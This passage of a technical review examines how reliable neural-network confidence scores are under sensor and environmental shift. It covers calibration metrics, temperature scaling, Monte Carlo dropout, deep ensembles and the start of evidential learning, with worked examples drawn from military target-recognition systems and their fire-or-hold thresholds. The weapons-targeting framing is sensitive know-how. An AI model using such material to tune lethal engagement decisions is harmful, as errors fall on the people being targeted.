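# Reliability of neural network uncertainty estimates under sensor and environmental shift

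## Confidence, calibration and changing conditions

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies military objects, such as tanks, trucks or radar sets, in camera, thermal or radar data. Recent systems usually identify objects with a neural network, a program whose internal numbers engineers adjust on many labelled examples until its answers match the labels. The network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. Designers can set a minimum score below which the weapon holds fire or passes the image to a person.

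A confidence threshold is a reliable safeguard only if the network's confidence figures match how often it is right. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right 95 times in 100 on the test range, a commander may decide to accept the five errors. In another season, over different ground, with a different sensor or against an opponent who has changed his habits, the network will still report 0.95 for some answers, but those answers may be right 95 times in 100, or 70. Most of the public evidence on this comes from civilian data (photographs, medical scans, satellite images) and applies to weapons only by analogy.

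### From raw outputs to an abstention threshold

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, the logit, for each class in its list. Logits can be negative or far above one. A function with the name softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and bus, and an image yields logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model predicts "tank", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is 0.936.

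Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so an image with low logits for every class can receive the same confidence as a clear example of one class. The probabilities also sum to 1 across the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

An abstention threshold is the confidence below which a system declines to act or refers the case to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair: a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the confidence for input $x$ reaches the threshold and $g(x)=0$ otherwise. Two quantities then sum up its performance:

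$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system does not abstain. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if more confident answers are more often correct. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a designer can either fix the tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk.

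Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that confidence used for abstention only has to rank the answers, with the likelier errors at the bottom, and need not be a true probability. This is correct as long as the threshold is set on data from the conditions of use. But a person who reads 0.95 as "one error in twenty" needs the confidence to be a true probability.

### Calibration, with an example

What that person wants is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

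$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues found that a small network of an older design came close to this on a set of photographs in 100 classes, while a much deeper and more accurate network had an average confidence well above its accuracy. The word for this is overconfidence: confidence higher than the share of predictions that are right.

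No finite test can check the definition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in it and $n$ the total.

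A hypothetical test uses 1,000 images of vehicles, first in clear weather and then in fog. The network's confidences are the same both times.

| Confidence | Images | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 420 (70%) |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 (75%) | 150 (50%) |
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) |

In clear weather, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in every bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also zero. In fog, the gaps are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.235. With an abstention threshold of 0.9, coverage is 60% in both conditions because the confidences are the same, but selective risk rises from 5% in clear weather to 30% in fog.

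The confidence ranking still holds in fog, and the images at 0.95 are still the most likely to be right, but 30% of them are now wrong. On these figures, no threshold brings the error rate back to 5%, and an operator who watches only confidence and coverage sees nothing unusual. If the first group's confidence had dropped to 0.70 along with its accuracy, the same threshold would have stopped every engagement, which would be a nuisance but is how the designer intended the system to fail.

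The other two common measures score the whole set of probabilities, case by case. The Brier score is a squared error. In the form that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use, averaged over $n$ cases, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of case $i$ and 0 for the rest. (Some authors leave out the division by $K$, so scores from different papers may differ by a constant factor.) The negative log-likelihood looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true class:

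$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Guo and colleagues write it as a sum, without the $1/n$. Lower is better for both.

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not, because, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the 1,000 images were half tanks and half trucks, a network that output 0.5 for each image would have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.693. The network in the table has a Brier score of 0.110 and an NLL of 0.357 in clear weather. In fog these rise to 0.283 and 0.883, both worse than always outputting 0.5, although 61.5% of its answers are still right. The 180 confident errors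 account for most of both scores. Each contributes 3.0 to the NLL sum, compared with 0.05 for a right answer at the same confidence.

### What the definition leaves open

The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over inputs and labels from one particular source. Guo and colleagues state that it runs over the joint distribution of the two, and Geifman and El-Yaniv begin their definitions of coverage and risk by fixing that distribution. Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a set of conditions, and good calibration on one test range does not by itself establish good calibration on the next. Ovadia and colleagues found that networks adjusted on held-out data were well calibrated on test data from the same source, but that this did not guarantee calibration on shifted data. Snoek and Nado (2020), in a short account of the same study under the same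 title, describe the models as becoming "confidently wrong", as happened to a US Air Force target classifier. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that better calibration under new conditions often meant worse calibration under the old ones.

Calibration also doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. In clear weather, 30 of the 600 answers given at 0.95 confidence are errors, but they have the same confidence as the 570 correct ones. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the 600 vehicles stand in the open, where the network gets 495 right, and 100 stand under camouflage netting, where it gets 75 right. With 570 correct in total, the network is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.95 understates its accuracy in the open (99%) and greatly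 overstates it under netting (75%). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient, who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. Someone about to fire on a vehicle likewise needs to know how reliable the network's answer is for that vehicle.

### Two sources of uncertainty

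A confidence of 0.55 can have different causes. A vehicle may be so far away that a tank and a truck would fill the same few pixels, or it may be in plain view but surrounded by snow, which the training images did not include. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more training data would not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more training data could reduce.

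Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin toss and a Swahili word to illustrate the difference between uncertainty that more knowledge can remove and uncertainty that it can't. Someone who knows no Swahili gives a probability of one half both to a coin landing heads and to "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail", but only the second question can be settled by checking a dictionary. They also show that averaging predictions hides this difference. A coin known to be fair has a probability of one half of landing heads, and so does a coin of completely unknown bias after averaging over all the biases it might have. Softmax confidence is also a single number, so it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from.

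The source of uncertainty matters mainly when a system may decline to answer, because the remedies differ. The distant vehicle calls for a closer look or a second sensor, while the one in snow calls for new training images. Whether more training data can reduce uncertainty also depends on the equipment. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data contain one measurement per object but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second measurement removes ambiguity that no number of extra examples could, but it also makes the learning problem harder, so the model needs more examples.

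The usual way to put numbers on the split uses entropy, a measure $H$ of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Write $D$ for the training data and $J$ for whatever unknown fact about the world the data should reveal. On average over data sets,

$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D)$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if $J$ were known. The second term, the mutual information, is the epistemic uncertainty, which knowing $J$ would remove.

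Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this measure and the textbook definition can contradict each other. In his construction, all the training data come from one condition, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about $J$. In a second condition, $J$ alone decides the label. The formula classes all the uncertainty about the second condition as epistemic, but no amount of data from the first condition reduces it, while one labelled example from the second removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The construction is extreme, since summer pictures of a tank do carry some information about its shape in snow, but the result fades gradually as the conditions begin to overlap. If a share $\eta$ of the training data comes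 from the second condition, a sample of $n$ examples reduces the uncertainty very little until $n$ is of the order of $1/\eta$. A target-recognition network therefore needs training data from the new conditions, and another year of images from the same range may not reduce its uncertainty about them.

Some researchers dispute the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) says that researchers use the two terms in different ways. *Position* (2025) argues that the two cannot be separated exactly. It cites results in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which are meant for that purpose. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists both critics of this kind and defenders who think the distinction is sound and blame the mathematics in current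 use. The distinction remains useful for thinking about causes of doubt, but any claim that a product measures the two separately needs evidence.

### Four kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and those in which it is used. *Shift Happens* (2021) formally defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. This distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Researchers developed these categories on civilian problems, so the military examples here are invented.

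Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list causes such as night instead of day, more fog than the designers expected, a camera that produces blurred images and a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define individual selection bias in the same way. Using a network trained on summer images of armoured vehicles on a winter front is an example of covariate shift, because the images look different but the correct labels for the vehicles are the same.

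Calibration can suffer even when the link between image and class has not changed. A perfect classifier, one that gave the true probability for each image, would stay calibrated. A real network's confidence is right only on average over a mixture of images, and that mixture can change. In the earlier example of 600 vehicles given a confidence of 0.95, 100 were under netting. If the enemy puts 400 under netting instead and the success rates stay the same, the network correctly classifies 198 of the 200 in the open and 300 of the 400 under nets, which is 83% overall, while its confidence remains 0.95.

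Label shift is a change in the class proportions, $p(y)$, while the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift (*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, 2024). In the standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), a pneumonia detector is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and then used in an outbreak. The effect can be drastic in military use. Suppose a network is calibrated on equal numbers of tanks and trucks, then used on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank. With equal numbers, an output of 0.95 for "tank" means the vehicle is 19 times as likely to be a tank as a truck. On the road, there are 99 trucks for every tank, so the odds fall to 19 to 99 and the same output is right about 16% of the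 time.

A change in class proportions is also the kind of shift most likely to be correctable. Lipton and colleagues show that, to estimate the new proportions and correct for them, we need only know which classes the network confuses and how often it predicts each class on unlabelled images from the field. Their method assumes that each class looks the same as it did in training and that the field contains no new classes.

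In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same, so the same appearance comes to mean something different. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The same shift occurs when an adversary starts to carry rocket launchers in ordinary cargo trucks, whose outline a classifier has learned to label "civilian". *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general. It is also hard to detect, because in the pure case the distribution of images does not change. A monitor that checks only images will therefore miss it, and detecting it requires the true identities of some of the vehicles.

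The last kind of shift is the appearance of classes that were not in the training set. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues classify it as label shift, though it does not fit the definition that Lipton and colleagues use. Snoek and Nado give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. The same problem arises when a target-recognition network encounters a new type of drone, an unfamiliar ambulance or an inflatable decoy. Every class the network can choose is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. But the softmax outputs for $K$ classes sum to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$, or 0.1 for a network with ten classes. The network is therefore always overconfident on such objects, and at best its confidence will be low enough to fall below the threshold.

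In practice, different kinds of shift occur together. A new theatre of war brings different weather, a different mix of vehicles and some vehicles that nobody photographed in advance. The same is true of civilian test data. In four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, the mix of classes changed along with the scanner, location or image style, so a loss of calibration in those tasks cannot be attributed to one cause.

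## Temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in theory

Temperature scaling adjusts the outputs of one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with randomly disabled units, and a deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. All three methods produce ordinary class probabilities, so the same abstention threshold works with each. They differ in how much computation they need and in their assumptions about future images.

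### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the network as it is and divides its logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logits 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and bus give a confidence of 0.94 at $T=1$. At $T=2$ they become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. Very high temperatures bring every class probability close to $1/K$, and temperatures near zero push the top class's probability towards 1.

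To find $T$, an engineer needs labelled images that the network has not trained on. The best temperature is the one that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on them:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so fitting it takes a fraction of a second, and using it adds one division per logit. Guo and colleagues report that it cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 classes from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of parameters to the logits, raised the same network's error to 25.5% because it had far too many parameters to fit on a small held-out set.

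Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the fitting problem, written in terms of $1/T$, has a single solution as long as the held-out set contains at least one error. If the network gets every held-out image right, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 1. On a small set, a perfect score may be luck, in which case the method creates the overconfidence it was supposed to remove. This could happen at a test range with a few dozen labelled images of a rare vehicle. As a simple precaution, they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

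They also show that, at the best temperature, the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss on the held-out images. The temperature therefore matches average uncertainty to average error only on that set of images.

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order, so the predicted class never changes. The ordering of images by confidence barely changes either. With two classes it can't change, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A threshold of 0.9 after scaling with $T=2$ then selects the same images as a threshold of 0.988 before scaling. With three classes, the order can change slightly. For example, an image with logits 4, 1.4 and −6 has a confidence of 0.931, and an image with logits 4, 1 and 0 has 0.936. At $T=2$ the first image has the higher confidence, 0.78 against 0.74, because one close competing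 class now lowers confidence less than two more distant ones.

Such swaps are rare in practice, according to Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compare a system that can abstain with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones, and identify poor ranking as one source of the shortfall. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. It can therefore make a confidence of 0.95 correspond to one error in twenty, but at a fixed coverage the system still answers on nearly the same images and makes nearly the same errors. Scores that draw on several models, or on more of the network's internal computation, can change the ranking.

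The assumption that fails under shift is explicit in Guo and colleagues' paper: the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. An engineer fits $T$ once, on old conditions, and nothing in the formula reacts when conditions change. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out the consequence for a simple case, a linear classifier on network-shaped data such as citation links. With two classes and a logit gap $t$, a model calibrated on the old data has

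$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{accuracy after the shift} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how much the shift has weakened the signal relative to the noise. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, answers at a confidence of 0.95 are right 81% of the time. The correct new temperature is $1/\kappa$, here 2, but finding it without labels requires an estimate of the model's accuracy in the new conditions. Bahi's own method for this halved the calibration gap on artificial shifts and was unreliable on five real data sets. A temperature chosen with the true labels repaired calibration on all five. This is a single-author preprint about a model much simpler than an image classifier, though the obstacle it identifies, the missing labels, is the same for a weapon in a new theatre.

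A single temperature may also be unable to correct the confidence on every kind of input. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that when classes overlap, some networks stay miscalibrated even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution. The previous section's example of vehicles under camouflage netting gives an idea of why. If a vehicle in the open and one under netting produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature, even though the network is right 99% of the time on vehicles in the open and 75% of the time on those under netting.

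### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that randomly sets a share of the network's internal units to zero at each step, which keeps the network from depending on any particular combination of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, propose leaving it on. The system runs the same image through the network $S$ times, with a new random set of units zeroed each time. The average of the $S$ sets of probabilities gives the confidence, and the spread between runs is meant to measure the model's uncertainty.

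Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training if the network already uses dropout, but it takes $S$ runs per image instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani note that the runs can happen in parallel without delaying the result. Computation still grows $S$-fold, which matters more on a missile or small drone than in a data centre.

The case for reading the spread as uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian forecaster doesn't settle on one set of weights $\omega$ (the network's adjustable numbers) but averages over all of them, in proportion to how plausible the training data $D$ make each one:

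$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

The second factor, the posterior, is out of computational reach for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to resemble it as closely as possible, by minimizing

$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

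Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training images and labels. The first term rewards a good fit to them. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. It penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior $p(\omega)$, which describes how plausible the weights are before any data are seen. Gal and Ghahramani define $q$ by taking one fixed weight matrix per layer and setting random columns of it to zero. If training approximates the first term with a single random draw per image, the expression reduces to the usual loss for training with dropout and a penalty on large weights. Training a network this way therefore fits $q$, and each of the $S$ runs uses weights sampled from it.

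This derivation shows that dropout training looks for the best $q$ within a certain family. Even the best $q$ in that family may approximate the posterior poorly, and most of the objections start from that possibility.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the dropout distribution stays the same if every training example is repeated any number of times. A real posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but the dropout distribution doesn't narrow here because the designer fixes the dropout rate beforehand. They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since nobody trains on exact copies, and mention a later variant that learns the rate from the data. In the standard method, however, the designer's choice of rate still determines part of the spread.

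Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, attack the shape of $q$ itself. Each weight is either at its trained value or at zero, so a model with ten weights has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible versions. In their small curve-fitting test, none of the 1,024 was the true curve, so dropout gave the truth a probability of exactly zero. A probability of zero for one exact curve would matter little if the other curves lay close around it, spread out according to what the data leave open. But their positions follow from the trained weights and the random zeros, and have nothing to do with the gaps in the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. (*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) makes a related complaint about a different variant, whose prior generally leads to no valid posterior.)

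For abstention, the philosophy matters less than whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs, and experiments conflict on whether dropout's does. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far beyond the last one. All the predictions were senseless, but the dropout runs varied enough to give warning. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. Uncertainty from two standard Bayesian methods grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's spread stayed nearly constant throughout. In two dimensions, dropout's spread was again no wider in the region without data, although its errors there were large.

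These are toy problems with small networks, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. Even so, the two results together show that whether the spread widens far from the data depends on the network and the problem, and that the mathematics of dropout does not guarantee it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, which found regions of "spurious confidence" where dropout underestimates uncertainty. An engineer who wants to rely on dropout under shift therefore has to test whether the runs disagree on the new kind of image.

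### Deep ensembles

For a deep ensemble, an engineer trains $M$ networks separately, usually with the same design and on the same images, and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of network $m$. The members differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, name the starting weights as the main source of variety. Giving each member a different sample of the data, a standard trick with older kinds of model, often backfires with deep networks because each member then has fewer distinct examples to learn from. Training, storage and use all cost about $M$ times as much as for one network. Cheaper variants let the members share most of their weights.

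Ensemble members agree on the training images because they are all trained to match the same labels. On inputs unlike any of those images, training doesn't force them to agree, and each member's prediction depends partly on its random starting weights. Djupskås and colleagues saw this in their curve-fitting problem. The spread of a single dropout network's predictions was nearly constant, but networks trained from different random starts diverged where data were missing, and combining them gave uncertainty estimates much closer to those of the Bayesian methods.

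*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites an explanation by Fort and colleagues. Many very different sets of weights fit the training data well, and they lie in separate basins, with weights that fit poorly between them. The usual variational methods explore around one basin, so they miss the uncertainty that comes from having several quite different solutions. Networks trained from different starting points can end up in different basins.

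Disagreement also lowers the averaged confidence, which is what the threshold acts on. Suppose five members each give one of two classes a probability of 0.95, but three favour tank and two favour truck. The averaged probability of tank is 0.59, and a threshold of 0.9 stops the engagement. Five members that all gave tank 0.59 would produce the same average for a different reason. The difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy of the members separates the two cases:

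$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The mutual information from the previous section is 0.48 for the divided members and 0 for the unanimous ones. Here the unknown fact is the choice of ensemble member. A designer can set a second threshold on the mutual information.

Agreement among ensemble members is much weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable than disagreement is that it is unreliable. Osband and colleagues describe a case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. If the program has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, so the members agree even about situations the program has never encountered. In target recognition, all the tanks in the training images might stand on bare earth and all the trucks on asphalt. Five networks of the same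 design could then all learn to classify the ground instead of the vehicle. All five would confidently label a tank on an asphalt road as a truck, and neither their average prediction nor their level of disagreement would indicate a problem.

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to add to each member a second, random network that stays fixed during training. Training makes the sum of the two networks fit the data, but away from the data the random networks make the members' predictions differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure, which also adds noise to the training labels, reproduces exact Bayesian inference. Osband and colleagues tested it on reinforcement learning tasks, so their results don't establish whether it helps image classifiers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite evidence that members trained jointly to be different can learn to disagree in ways that bring no improvement.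 They also cite work by Abe and colleagues on whether deliberately increasing variety helps large networks at all, which is still debated.

### The dispute over averaging and calibration

Roschewitz and colleagues cite two 2021 papers with evidence against the reputation of ensembles for good calibration. Rahaman and Thiéry found that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. Wu and Gales showed that an average of well-calibrated networks need not be well calibrated. Fredsgaard and Schmidt, citing the same paper, add that the average can be underconfident.

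When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its confidence is never higher than their average confidence, and it is lower whenever they choose different classes. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a typical member, because the other members outvote individual mistakes. Averaging therefore corrects for overconfidence in the members, but it makes the ensemble underconfident if they were already calibrated.

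In a simplified example, an ensemble has three networks that choose between two classes. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Networks in a real ensemble make many of the same errors, so the example exaggerates the effect of combining them. In one version, each network assigns its chosen class a probability of 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated, and in the other it assigns 0.95.

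| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibrated member | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average of three such members | 90% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.122 |
| One overconfident member | 80% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| Average of three such members | 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.096 |

Averaging ruins the calibration of the calibrated members and improves that of the overconfident ones. The Brier score improves in both cases, and this is no accident. For a convex loss, such as the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood, Fredsgaard and Schmidt give the decomposition

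$$\text{loss of the average} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{ambiguity}$$

where the ambiguity is never negative and grows as the members differ. Since this holds for every single image, it holds in fog and snow too: on these two scores an ensemble is never worse than its average member, whatever the shift. But if all the members do badly in snow, the guarantee allows the ensemble to do just as badly, and it doesn't cover expected calibration error (ECE) at all. Much of the dispute therefore turns on how overconfident the members were to begin with and which score the researcher reports.

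Wu and Gales favour calibrating the ensemble as a whole rather than each member separately. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared these approaches on image, graph, table and text data and found that one temperature fitted to the whole ensemble generally matched or beat separate temperatures for each member. Fitting that single temperature requires held-out data that no member has trained on, which leaves less training data for each member, so they also propose a compromise with partly overlapping held-out sets. Applying a temperature to the members before averaging can change the predicted class, which can't happen with a single network.

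Roschewitz and colleagues, however, recommend calibrating the members before averaging if conditions are likely to change. A possible reason, based on the table, is that calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble in the old conditions. If the shift then pushes the members towards overconfidence, the two errors partly cancel. A weapon built this way would hold fire more often than necessary in the old conditions to gain a safety margin in new ones, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the margin is wide enough.

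### Limits on every method

Some calibration failures affect every method that computes confidence from the image alone. Two environments can produce identical images with different labels, as with the rocket launchers in cargo trucks in the previous section. If 95 out of 100 trucks of a certain appearance are civilian in the first environment and only 60 are in the second, a network still assigns them the same confidence in both. A confidence of 0.95 is calibrated in the first environment but overconfident in the second, and lowering it to 0.60 makes the network underconfident in the first. Dropout runs and additional ensemble members don't help because they also use only the image, as do the evidential networks discussed in the next section.

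In the extreme case, the labels of two classes are swapped in the second world. A network that is right on a share $a$ of the images in one world is then right on $1-a$ in the other, and the only confidence that is calibrated in both is 0.5. No method can therefore stay calibrated under every shift and still be informative, so any guarantee of calibration in new conditions depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

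Under covariate shift, where only the mix of images changes, old labelled data can stand in for new data if each old image counts in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. This is importance weighting:

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)] = E_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the earlier example, 500 of the 600 vehicles stood in the open and 100 under netting, but in the field the numbers were 200 and 400. Each old image of a vehicle in the open therefore gets a weight of 0.4, and each netted one a weight of 4. The weighted number of correct answers is 495 × 0.4 + 75 × 4 = 498 out of 600, or 83%, which is the true accuracy in the field. An engineer can use the same weights to fit a new temperature without new labels. Rabanser and Papernot list importance weighting as one remedy for the part of a system's shortfall that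 comes from shift.

Even correct weights reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 600 weighted images carry about as much information as 214 unweighted ones. If the old data had held only two netted vehicles, the estimate for two thirds of the field would rest on those two images. If it had held none, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ would be zero for netted vehicles, the weight would be undefined, and the old data could not be used to estimate accuracy on them. Reweighting therefore helps only where old and new inputs overlap. Images from a range that has never had snow, for example, cannot be reweighted to represent a winter campaign. Even with some overlap, an engineer must estimate the weights from unlabelled images. If a program can distinguish old images from new ones almost perfectly, most of the estimated weights will be close to zero and a few will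 be enormous.

Far outside that overlap, one might hope that a network would at least become unsure. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a case in which an ordinary classifier gives a point far from its training data a probability of 1. The reason lies in how most image networks work. Their units are usually rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built only from these and from weighted sums is made of flat pieces. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the network eventually stays on one piece, and from there its logits follow a straight line:

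$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha\, a + b$$

If one entry of $a$ is larger than the others, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. Suppose $b$ is zero and a sensor setting doubles every pixel value. The logits 4, 1 and 0 become 8, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises from 0.936 to 0.997, although the image contains no new information about the vehicle.

A temperature of 2 would cancel that doubling, but the next doubling would undo the correction. Every ensemble member and every dropout run has the same tendency, so averaging lowers the confidence only if they become certain of different classes. Real images can't go infinitely far, since pixel values have a maximum and most systems rescale each image. The argument therefore proves only that nothing in a network's construction makes confidence fall as images become less familiar, not that the network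 will be confident about a tank in snow.

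## Evidential deep learning, its critics and its defenders

Dropout and ensembles measure uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output both class probabilities and an estimate of its own uncertainty. Critics accept that this uncertainty estimate often helps to spot unfamiliar images, but they dispute that it measures the network's lack of knowledge.

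### From evidence to uncertainty

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function that sets negative outputs to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. They call the resulting numbers evidence, meaning the support that the network finds in the image for each class. Adding one to the evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over whole sets of class probabilities:

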